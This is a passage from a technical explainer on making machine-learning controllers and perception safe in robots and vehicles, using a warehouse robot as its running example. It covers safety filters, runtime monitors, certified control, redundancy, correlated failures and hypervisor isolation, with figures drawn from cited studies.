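The proof holds only if the model is accurate, so they also tested each controller together with its filter. A controller passed if at most 8 of 300 new runs were unsafe, which gives 95% confidence that the true proportion of unsafe runs is below 5%. Of 120 controllers trained without a filter, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed with a filter added. This is useful evidence about the combined system, but 5% is far above the warehouse robot's limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million encounters.

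### When no command is permitted

Two constraints that are easy to satisfy separately can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the warehouse robot carries a stack of glass that falls over if the robot brakes harder than 0.5 m/s². At 2 m/s and 3 m from an obstacle, the barrier condition requires braking of at least 0.57 m/s², so no command satisfies both constraints.

The best solution is to allow for both constraints when choosing h. If the robot can reliably brake at only 0.5 m/s², its stopping distance from 2 m/s is 4.6 m, and h becomes d − 0.3v − v². At a clearance of 5 m, where the original filter let the robot accelerate, the new one requires braking at 0.37 m/s². The robot slows down much earlier, and the conflict never arises.

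Conflicts can still arise when conditions differ from the model's assumptions. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, the clearance shrinks faster than the filter's designers assumed. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and the person is less than 2.88 m away, the robot would need to brake harder than 1.5 m/s² to satisfy the barrier condition. A quadratic program then has no solution, so engineers have to decide in advance what the robot should do in that case.

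One common method lets the program violate the less important constraints but adds a large penalty for the amount of violation, called slack. The robot could then drop the glass to avoid hitting the person. If the robot cannot satisfy even the constraint that protects the person, it should do as little harm as it can. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pushing their humanoid near a protected area. In runs where every design failed, the robot with FAITH intruded 40% less far on average than the unfiltered one. After strong pushes, it gave up its balance and fell away from the area.

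A larger safety margin can make constraints more likely to conflict. When Kushwaha and Biron multiplied the margin by eight for a cart balancing a pole, the constraints became impossible to satisfy together. In another task, a robot in a corridor had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall. The filter checked only one step ahead, so it often acted too late, and 26% of runs were unsafe. None of the margins they tried fixed this.

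### Training with the filter in place

A filter that always picks the nearest safe command can also leave the robot stuck. If the network keeps commanding the warehouse robot to drive straight at a pallet, the filter will stop it in front of the pallet and hold it there. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a simulation in which a filter created a sticking point like this on the edge of the recoverable set. The sticking point disappeared after the controller was trained with the filter.

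The filter can also push the system into situations that the network was not trained on. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm to unusual heights, where the network behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. Park and colleagues added a planned route around the obstacle and back to the original path. This raised the share of tasks completed without a collision from 47.19% to 49.69%, a small gain for a test with only 10 runs per task. Building the constraint into the process that generates the movements may work better. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports 82.81% of runs without a collision and 81.62% of tasks completed on the same benchmark.

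Training with the filter lets the network learn which commands will get through. In a simulated driving task, Zhang and colleagues found that the average return fell from 19.20 to 8.96 when they trained without it. In theory, if the filter blocks only commands that would leave the recoverable set, the best controller trained behind it performs as well as the best safe controller. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this with experiments in which a valid filter prevented all violations and the return was at least as high as with other training methods. An approximate filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

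A poor filter still reduces performance. Kushwaha and Biron tested simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. Unfiltered controllers scored 7,267 on average, mostly by breaking the limit. When a filter was added after training, with a safety margin large enough to pass the 5% test, they scored 543. Controllers trained with the filter scored about 1,100 when held to the same test. Controllers trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding scored about 2,700, and eight of ten passed the test. The filter needed a large margin because its model of feet hitting the ground was inaccurate, and the robots stayed safe mainly by moving slowly.

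Training behind a filter can also fail completely. In 4 of 10 runs with the cart and pole, Kushwaha and Biron's controller learned nothing. In one of these, the filter turned more than half of the possible commands into the same safe command, so the learning algorithm could not rank them. A small penalty for each correction fixed all four runs, because it favoured commands that the filter would not change.

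As with the Simplex backup, penalties during training make a network less dependent on the filter. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles. A network trained with a filter succeeded in 98.8% of tests with the filter but only 38.7% without it, while a network that never had a filter succeeded in 51.4%. Adding penalties for unsafe commands during training raised the success rates to 99.0% with the filter and 92.7% without it.

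Yang and colleagues see this as a reason to leave the filter out of the finished robot, because noisy sensors and limited computing power make it hard to run on a humanoid. Without the filter, however, the robot failed in about 7% of tests instead of 1%, and its safety again depended on an unverified network.

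## Monitoring perception when no simple check exists

A decision module or safety filter can test a command against physics, because the robot's speed and brakes determine whether it can stop in time. No comparable test exists for a camera network that fails to detect a person. Its output is a list of detected people, and a list with one person missing looks like a correct list for an emptier aisle.

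The warehouse robot has avoided this problem so far because its laser scanner stops it for any solid object, person or pallet. To regain the speed lost to these stops, engineers would have to let the robot drive close to objects that the network identifies as pallets, which would endanger any person it mistook for one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma for a car's emergency brake. A car that stops for every object its laser detects is too cautious to be useful, but raw pixel values do not show whether a collision is coming.

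Engineers therefore have to monitor the network's inputs, internal values or outputs, or compare its results with data from other sensors. Ferreira and colleagues classify monitors this way in their survey but don't rank the methods because the published results conflict. In one benchmark, several methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

### Checks on the input

The simplest monitors measure an image before the network processes it. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes one for a Renault factory, where a network inspects photographs of welds. Tests with altered photographs showed that the network's performance dropped sharply outside a certain range of brightness, so the monitor raises an alarm when an image is too dark or too bright. It has a similar rule for blur.

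An independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor caught 90% to 100% of the badly degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, but only 68% to 79% of the images it flagged were actually degraded. The test did not measure how often the network had misjudged the weld.

Rules like these work well for sensor defects, lighting and weather, but they cannot detect a new kind of object in a sharp, well-lit picture. An autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them, sometimes can. It rebuilds images like those in its training data well and others badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar scene. However, Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. A scene that is unfamiliar to the autoencoder may be easy for the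 perception network, or vice versa.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution, and many researchers have tried to detect errors by detecting such inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show how much the two tasks differ. In one of their examples, an image classifier correctly classifies 93.7% of ordinary test pictures, but only 80.4% when they brighten the pictures by a factor of 2 and 37.9% at a factor of 4.

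It is unclear at what brightness a picture becomes out-of-distribution. When pictures are brightened by a factor of 2, the classifier still gets four in five right. If a monitor rejects all of these pictures, four in five of its alarms are therefore false, and if it accepts them all, it lets through the one in five that the classifier gets wrong. Neither policy catches the classifier's errors on ordinary pictures, 6.3% of which it gets wrong.

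Guérin and colleagues also calculated how much a perfect out-of-distribution detector would help. They could simulate one because they had assembled the test sets and so knew where each picture came from. In most tests with objects from categories the classifier had never learned, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed more when the unusual pictures were distorted or maliciously altered. They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by how many of the classifier's errors they catch.

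### Activations, confidence and disagreement

A monitor can look for errors more directly by examining the network's internal values, or activations. To build a box monitor, engineers record the activations that the training images produce and calculate the smallest boxes that contain them. At run time, activations outside the boxes trigger an alarm. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving out training images the network gets wrong raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. However, a network has many layers, and there is no reliable rule for choosing which to monitor.

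Other monitors use the network's confidence. A classifier usually gives each category a score, and a low top score is a warning, but networks are often confident when they are wrong, so a high score is only weak reassurance. Engineers can get a better estimate of uncertainty by training several networks, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021), an earlier survey, notes that ensembles have repeatedly performed well. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs a single network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Both methods multiply the computing needed for each image, which is a problem for a battery-powered robot.

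An uncertainty wrapper leaves the network unchanged and estimates how often it is wrong in the current conditions. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes its two parts. One estimates whether the system is being used within its intended scope. The other uses a decision tree to group situations and assigns each group an error rate measured on representative data not used to build the tree. For the robot, the tree might put distant people in dim light into a group with a 2% miss rate, and the robot could slow down in those situations. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the method to combine estimates from successive measurements.

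The wrapper's estimates are limited by the data behind them. Supporting the robot's target of 10⁻⁷ for one group would take 30 million encounters in that group alone without a miss.

Some researchers account for perception uncertainty when planning the robot's movements. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) derives a statistical guarantee for a whole navigation system, which remains valid for obstacles with new shapes and arrangements. But the guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still, so it does not cover people moving around a warehouse.

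### Three monitors for a runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. Another measures four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, and rejects images with extreme values. The third is a box monitor. By a strict standard for locating the runway, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

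| Monitor | Images rejected | Network errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 21% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% |
| Activations (box monitor) | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of the errors. The position and image checks therefore did hardly better than chance, and the box monitor did about twice as well. Using all three together reduced the error rate among accepted images only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

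The image check was much more useful on images that Dario and colleagues had deliberately corrupted. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image check rejected them all, while the box monitor caught only 6% of the errors. But the image check also rejected nearly every image with the mildest noise, although the network was right on two-thirds of those. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

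### Consistency over time and between sensors

A monitor can check more in a sequence of images than in a single image, because people do not vanish within a tenth of a second. Kaakai and Raffi propose monitoring on three timescales. Present-time monitoring checks whether the current value is within its limits. Near-past monitoring looks for patterns such as repeated oscillation in the output, and near-future monitoring extrapolates the current trend to predict whether the value will soon cross a limit. They reason that a single wrong answer does no harm in a well-designed system, so the main danger is an error that persists. Their weld monitor covers only the present, and they had no results yet for the other two timescales.

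Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor that checks consistency over time. Their framework, FAME, generates monitors from rules written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical thresholds and time limits to the kind of logic used for shields. They applied it to a pedestrian detector in a simulated car. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images while it remained there. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

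The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult scenarios, the detector failed to meet the requirement and gave no warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, low sun dazzled the camera and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised an alarm because the pedestrian could not have left the area so suddenly.

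The monitor gave no false alarms in 100 runs of ordinary scenarios, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. It caught 29 of 31 failures, and its true detection rate could be as low as 79% at the same confidence level.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But to apply this rule, a monitor would have to identify real pedestrians, which is the detector's own task. The same problem arises when the detector misses a person from the start, because there is no earlier detection to compare with.

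Yang and Wang also argue that FAME offers a route to certification under ISO 26262, which lets engineers divide an ASIL D requirement between independent parts with lower levels. They suggest pairing the network with a monitor built to ASIL B. However, the network would then have to meet ASIL B as well, and if it can't claim any integrity level, the monitor has to meet ASIL D by itself. Independence is also hard to argue when the monitor relies on the network's output. Even if the monitor is proven to apply its rule correctly, it can still miss pedestrians whom the rule does not cover.

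Comparing two sensors can reveal some of these errors. If one camera detects a person and a second camera pointed at the same place does not, one of them is probably wrong. Ferreira and colleagues consider such checks very powerful for geometry, but simple sensors cannot check a label. The robot's scanner can confirm that something is 2 m ahead, but not that it is a pallet.

### Certified control

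The monitors described so far look for signs of a mistake, but a confident, consistent mistake may show none. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the main controller to give the monitor evidence that the path is clear; otherwise, the monitor blocks the action.

They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, rarely intervenes without need, and reliably prevents collisions, but they argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot meet all three requirements. Suppose it brakes when the share of laser readings that come from nearby objects exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low, falling snow will stop the car on an empty road. If it is high, a motorcycle may block too few beams to trigger the brakes. Telling snow from motorcycles takes complicated software, which is hard to verify.

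In certified control, the unverified main controller does the complicated part. It removes the readings that it attributes to snow and sends the rest to the monitor as a certificate. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but cannot invent any. Each reading is direct evidence, because a beam reflected from 20 m away has travelled 20 m without hitting anything. The monitor then makes three checks:

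- Every point in the certificate is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend to the edges of the lane, and from top to bottom.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are below a set limit.

If all three hold, no object both taller and wider than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the controller misclassifies a person as snow and leaves out those readings, the certificate will have a gap larger than permitted, and the monitor will reject it.

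This works because checking such evidence is much easier than finding it. Jackson and colleagues built the system on a one-tenth-scale car and used confetti as snow. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the snow-filtering controller and its libraries. They proved by hand that the monitor's code was correct and used an automatic solver to confirm, for up to 100 points, that the checks rule out an obstacle. When they altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate.

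The guarantee does not cover objects thinner than the gaps, and it depends on the laser and the brakes working. If a bug in the controller produces a poor certificate, the car will stop on a clear road. The monitor also cannot tell a paper bag from a rock. A certificate could let the warehouse robot drive through drifting dust that would otherwise stop it, but no set of distances can prove that a solid object is a pallet and not a person.

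### How many alarms are real

For that question, the robot's engineers are left with monitors that are sometimes wrong. Suppose the network misses a person in 1 encounter in 1,000. The monitor catches 95% of these misses and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other encounters. These illustrative figures are much better than the runway results. In a million encounters, there would be:

- 1,000 misses, of which the monitor catches 950 and overlooks 50
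- 999,000 correct detections, of which 9,990 set off a false alarm

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are real. The monitor wrongly flags only 1% of correct detections, but there are 999 correct detections for every miss. At 10 encounters an hour, the monitor raises an alarm about every nine hours and a real one about every 105 hours.

The 50 overlooked misses amount to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, 500 times the robot's target of 10⁻⁷. Designers can try to improve each of the three figures.

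Better training data, brighter lighting or a narrower operational design domain might reduce the network's miss rate to 1 in 10,000. If the monitor still caught 95% of the misses, the number it overlooked would fall tenfold. But the remaining misses may also be the hardest for the monitor to catch. The share of alarms that are real would also fall, to just under 1%, because the rate of false alarms would stay the same.

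To reach the target without improving the network, the monitor would have to catch 99.99% of misses. Three monitors that each caught 95% would together almost achieve this if they failed independently, but would raise three times as many false alarms as one. Monitors that share the network's blind spots would fall well short.

Proving such a figure is also difficult. By the zero-failure rule, the monitor would have to catch about 30,000 misses without a failure. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting them would take 30 million encounters, as many as testing the whole robot would take. Staging the misses would be faster but would cover only known causes.

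Designers can limit the disruption from false alarms by ignoring alarms about objects that are nowhere near the robot's path, making the robot slow down instead of stopping, or requiring an alarm to persist before the robot reacts. At 10 images a second, a monitor that gave a false alarm on 1% of images would produce 360 false alarms an hour. Waiting for three more images before reacting would remove many of these, but at 2 m/s the robot travels another 0.6 m in that time, and engineers have to add this to its stopping distance.

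### Choosing the alarm threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and designers choose the score that triggers an alarm. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing this threshold for 24 monitors of image classifiers, each tested on nine kinds of unusual or manipulated images. The best thresholds came from tuning on examples of the same problem the monitor would later face. Since monitors are mainly meant for unforeseen problems, published results based on such tuning are probably too optimistic.

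Adding a mixture of other problems to the tuning data did not make up for this. When the real problem is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using only ordinary data and maximising

√(share of errors caught × share of correct answers accepted).

A common alternative is to set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct answers. This gave fewer false alarms but caught fewer errors, and it did worse on measures that balance the two. Setting the threshold to maximise the popular F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are real, was riskier. In 116 of 864 experiments, it led to a monitor that rejected everything.

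Such measures help researchers compare monitors, but they don't account for how much worse it is to hit a person than to stop unnecessarily. The robot's designers have a target, so they can work out the consequences of each threshold directly. The table gives illustrative figures for one monitor at three settings.

| Misses caught | False alarms | Time between alarms | Alarms that are real | Overlooked misses |
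|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 56 hours | 44% | 2,000 times the target |
| 95% | 1% | 9 hours | 9% | 500 times the target |
| 99% | 10% | 1 hour | 1% | 100 times the target |

Even at its most sensitive setting, the monitor falls far short of the target, and it interrupts the robot every hour. It would be more useful alongside the scanner than as a replacement for it. If the robot still stops for anything solid, and the network and monitor together miss a person in 5 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, the scanner could be allowed to fail once in 500 encounters instead of once in 10,000, provided its failures are independent of those of the network and monitor.

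## Making redundant channels independent

Multiplying the failure rates of the robot's network, monitor and scanner is valid only if the three fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several channels fail at once, so they fail together more often than the product predicts. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

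### Combining the answers

Comparing two channels can show that one is wrong but not which one, so the system needs a safe response to any disagreement. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew can still land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used a similar pair of programs around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red.

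With three channels, a voter can follow the majority, so the system keeps working when one channel fails. The voting rule also affects how often the robot stops needlessly. Suppose each channel misses 1 person in 1,000 and mistakes 1 pallet in 100 for a person, and all errors are independent.

| The robot stops if a person is detected by | People missed per million | Pallets mistaken for people per million |
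|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two channels | 1 | 19,900 |
| Both of two channels | 1,999 | 100 |
| At least two of three channels | 3 | 298 |

A system that stops when either of two channels detects a person misses the fewest people but almost doubles the false stops. Adding a third channel and stopping when at least two of the three detect a person removes most of the false stops and raises the misses only from one to three. The voter that combines the channels has no backup, so it has to be simple enough to verify.

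### Making the channels different

Running identical copies of a trained network protects against a broken chip, but every copy makes the same mistakes. TR 5469 therefore recommends combining redundancy with diversity. Developers can use different teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware, or pose the problem differently. For example, one of the robot's networks could detect people while another detects empty floor.

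Using different sensors adds more diversity because the channels then receive different information. A camera may miss a person in the dark. A laser scanner supplies its own light, but clear plastic may distort its readings. Fenn and colleagues describe a monitor with its own sensor that checks for conditions known to degrade a network, such as poor visibility. They also report the opposing view that a monitor should use the main system's inputs, because the main system will have better perception. Sharing those inputs would give the robot's monitor better data in most encounters, but a dirty lens could then impair both the network and the monitor.

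Pairing a network with a conventional channel, such as the scanner and its brake controller, also adds a different method and development process, but the conventional channel still cannot distinguish a person from a pallet.

### Dividing an integrity level

Safety standards give designers credit for independent channels. In ISO 26262 this is called decomposition. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, usually at lower ASILs, for separate parts of the system. If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts must add up to the original level. An ASIL D function can therefore become two ASIL B parts, or C and A, or D and QM.

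Each part must meet the original safety requirement by itself. Engineers also have to show that no single cause can disable both parts and that a failure in one cannot spread to the other.

Developers could split the robot's ASIL B stopping function into two ASIL A channels, or into a scanner at ASIL B and a network at QM. The second is easy to justify because it doesn't rely on the network for safety. For the first, developers would have to argue that the network meets ASIL A. More of the standard's techniques suit learned components at that level than at ASIL D, but developers would still lack a full specification to test the network against.

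Aviation has a similar scheme. Fenn and colleagues explain that if a function requires DAL A, the strictest level, the monitor and backup must meet DAL A, while the function they protect may be at DAL C. Designers can claim this reduction only once per design. The monitor must also detect every failure of the AI under all operating conditions, and no failure of the AI may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think isolation could satisfy the last condition, but they doubt that an AI function can reach DAL C or that a monitor can detect all its failures.

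*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the redundancy into a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. Separate encoders would convert camera images, laser scans and depth maps into a common numerical form, and the transformer would combine them. If one sensor failed, the others would still supply information. Kirchner and colleagues compare the encoders to independent channels and the combining step to a voter.

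This design might cope well with the loss of a sensor, but it does not provide two independent channels. In the planned implementation, software projects the laser points onto the camera image, and a single transformer processes the result. A fault in the transformer would affect the data from both sensors, and a calibration error could corrupt the combined image. Depth maps estimated from a camera image would also be lost if the camera failed. The proposal includes no experiments and leaves verifying independence to future work.

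### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all of them on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

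Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Some pairs were far worse than average. One program failed 2,297 times and another 936 times, so if their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice. They failed together 325 times, although they were written at different universities.

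The student programmers had made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of 0 or 180 degrees but not both. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. The students largely agreed about which parts of the task were hardest.

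The experiment covered one task and programs of about 1,000 lines or less, so the tenfold excess of joint failures may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson conclude that redundancy may improve reliability less than it would if versions failed independently, but they do not reject it. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made code so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions of the same program. If the same model writes every version, shared misunderstandings seem even more likely.

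### Inputs that are hard for every channel

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why isolated programmers can still produce programs that fail together. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. Hard inputs have a high θ. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

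P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product we would expect if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint failures more common than they would be under independence, even if the programmers work separately.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. Because inputs vary in difficulty, reaching that level takes 17 programs. If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding programs makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

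For the robot, suppose again that the network fails in 1 encounter in 1,000 and the scanner in 1 in 10,000. If they are independent, they fail together at the target rate of 10⁻⁷. But suppose all the failures occur in the hardest 1% of encounters, perhaps with people partly hidden by stacked goods. To produce the same averages, the network must fail in 10% of these encounters and the scanner in 1%. The rate of joint failure is then

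0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵,

or 100 times the target. Both channels would still pass their separate tests, and within the hard encounters their failures are independent.

Variation in difficulty can also help if different encounters are hard for each channel. If the network failed only in dim light and the scanner failed only behind clear plastic in bright light, they would never fail together. The benefit of using different sensors therefore depends on how much their hard situations overlap. Engineers can look for situations that might be hard for both channels, measure the two failure rates in each situation, and multiply those rates instead of the averages across all encounters.

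Debugging can increase the overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies how testing can make each version more reliable while making the versions less diverse. For example, if developers debug both of the robot's channels with the same staged encounters, the faults left in both will tend to appear in situations they did not stage.

### Shared errors between neural networks

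Different teams may train their networks on the same public images or start from the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) simulated several such cases with real-world data and found correlated errors throughout, particularly when models shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model.

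Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined three sets of models, the largest with 349. In one set, two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Models tended to agree more on their errors if they came from the same developer or were more accurate. Designers who choose the two most accurate models may therefore get less diversity than they expect.

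Voting can reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Part of the loss probably came from weighting weak and strong models equally.

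*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports more optimistic results for combining models. It tested five language models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their results, so their failures overlapped only partly. But even the lowest of these would remove most of the benefit of redundancy when failures are rare. If two channels each fail in 1 encounter in 1,000 and their failures have a correlation of 0.38, they fail together about once in 2,600 encounters, whereas independent channels would do so once in a million. The robot's detectors may not have the same correlation as language models doing arithmetic, but the example shows how small the correlation needs to be.

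Disagreement between two models can also signal an error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested this with probes, small classifiers that used a language model's internal activations to judge whether a claim was true. Comparing probes from two models exposed only 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, depending on the type of probe. Both probes were wrong on the rest, so there was no disagreement to detect.

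TR 5469 suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation can reveal many shared errors, but only those whose causes the simulator reproduces.

### When retraining weakens the monitor

A conventional monitor shares no training data with the network, but its usefulness can still depend on which mistakes the network makes. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) measured this effect in a simulated city. A neural network learned to drive by trial and error, while the monitor, a conventional program, used a separate laser sensor to trigger emergency braking.

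They saved five versions of the network during training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the trip with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have changed the trip so that the dangerous situation never arose.

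In normal traffic, training reduced the network's own crash rate from 0.95 per kilometre in version 1 to 0.29 in version 5, although version 3 was worse than version 2. The monitor stayed the same throughout. The table compares the two best versions, with version 2 first in each cell.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
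|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, 0.29 | 76%, 57% | 0.120, 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48, 0.32 | 73%, 54% | 0.130, 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69, 0.51 | 75%, 60% | 0.173, 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74, 0.55 | 74%, 60% | 0.192, 0.220 |

At all four levels of traffic, version 5 was safer than version 2 when neither had the monitor but more dangerous when both did. With twice the vehicles, version 5's crash rate was 26% lower than version 2's without the monitor and 18% higher with it.

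The figures for normal traffic show why. Without the monitor, version 2 would crash 50 times over 100 km, and the monitor could prevent 38 of these crashes. Version 5 would crash 29 times, and the monitor could prevent between 16 and 17. Training greatly reduced the crashes that the monitor could prevent, while the number it could not prevent rose slightly, from 12 to 12.5.

Separate tests would not have revealed this. Suppose an engineer measured the monitor's coverage with version 2, then retrained the network and measured only the new network's crash rate. From these two figures, the engineer would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5 with the monitor, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would be 39% too low.

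These simulated cars were far too dangerous for any real road. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. They studied a single training run, and the difference in normal traffic is small enough that it could be due to chance. Their setup also excluded accidents caused by the monitor, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking.

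They conclude that engineers must test the network and monitor together after every change to the network. The robot's hardest 1% of encounters show why. In a million encounters, the network misses 1,000 people, and the scanner stops the robot for 990 of them, which is 99% coverage. If retraining removes 800 of the misses but none of the 10 that the scanner also missed, the scanner covers 190 of the remaining 200, or 95%. An engineer who reused the 99% figure would expect two joint failures instead of 10.

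Separate tests can still support the weaker claim that the two channels fail together no more often than the scanner fails. If the scanner fails in at most 1 in 10,000 of all encounters, both channels fail together in at most 1 in 10,000, whatever the network does. This limit holds after retraining only if retraining doesn't change the encounters themselves, for example by making the robot drive closer to blind corners. A Simplex proof also remains valid after retraining.

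### Sharing one computer

Channels with different designs and sensors can still fail together if they run on the same computer. Separate computers avoid most of these failures but add cost, weight and power consumption. The Sant'Anna group instead uses a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these machines, called domains. The rich domain runs the neural network on Linux, and the safe domain runs the monitor and backup controller and operates the motors.

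| Shared resource | How the network's software could disable the monitor | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A bug or an intruder overwrites the monitor's data | Separate memory areas, with one-way buffers for messages |
| Processor time, caches and memory bus | Heavy computation delays the monitor | Reserved processor cores, cache space and memory bandwidth |
| Accelerator, such as a graphics chip | The network occupies it for an unpredictable time | A monitor that does not need the accelerator |
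| Power supply | An overload shuts down the whole computer | A separate supply for the monitor, and brakes that engage when power fails |

The hypervisor deals with the first two problems and can assign an accelerator to one domain, but it cannot protect either domain from a power cut.

The first test used an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. The safe domain had one processor core and a small real-time operating system, and the rich domain had the other three cores. Every 4 milliseconds the safe domain measured the pendulum's position, sent it to the network and waited for a command. If the command was late or the pendulum approached the edge of its estimated recoverable set, the backup took over.

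In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange took 3.98 milliseconds, barely within the limit. A slower one may be possible, but a late command would only trigger the backup. When someone pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup steadied it and then returned control. The safety guarantee strictly requires predicting the next state, but Nesti and colleagues left this step out to save computing time and relied instead on a cautious estimate of the recoverable set.

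The second test used a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s in a 20-metre corridor course with two turns. The safe domain measured distances with a laser scanner 10 times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe domain limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person approved a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe domain ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

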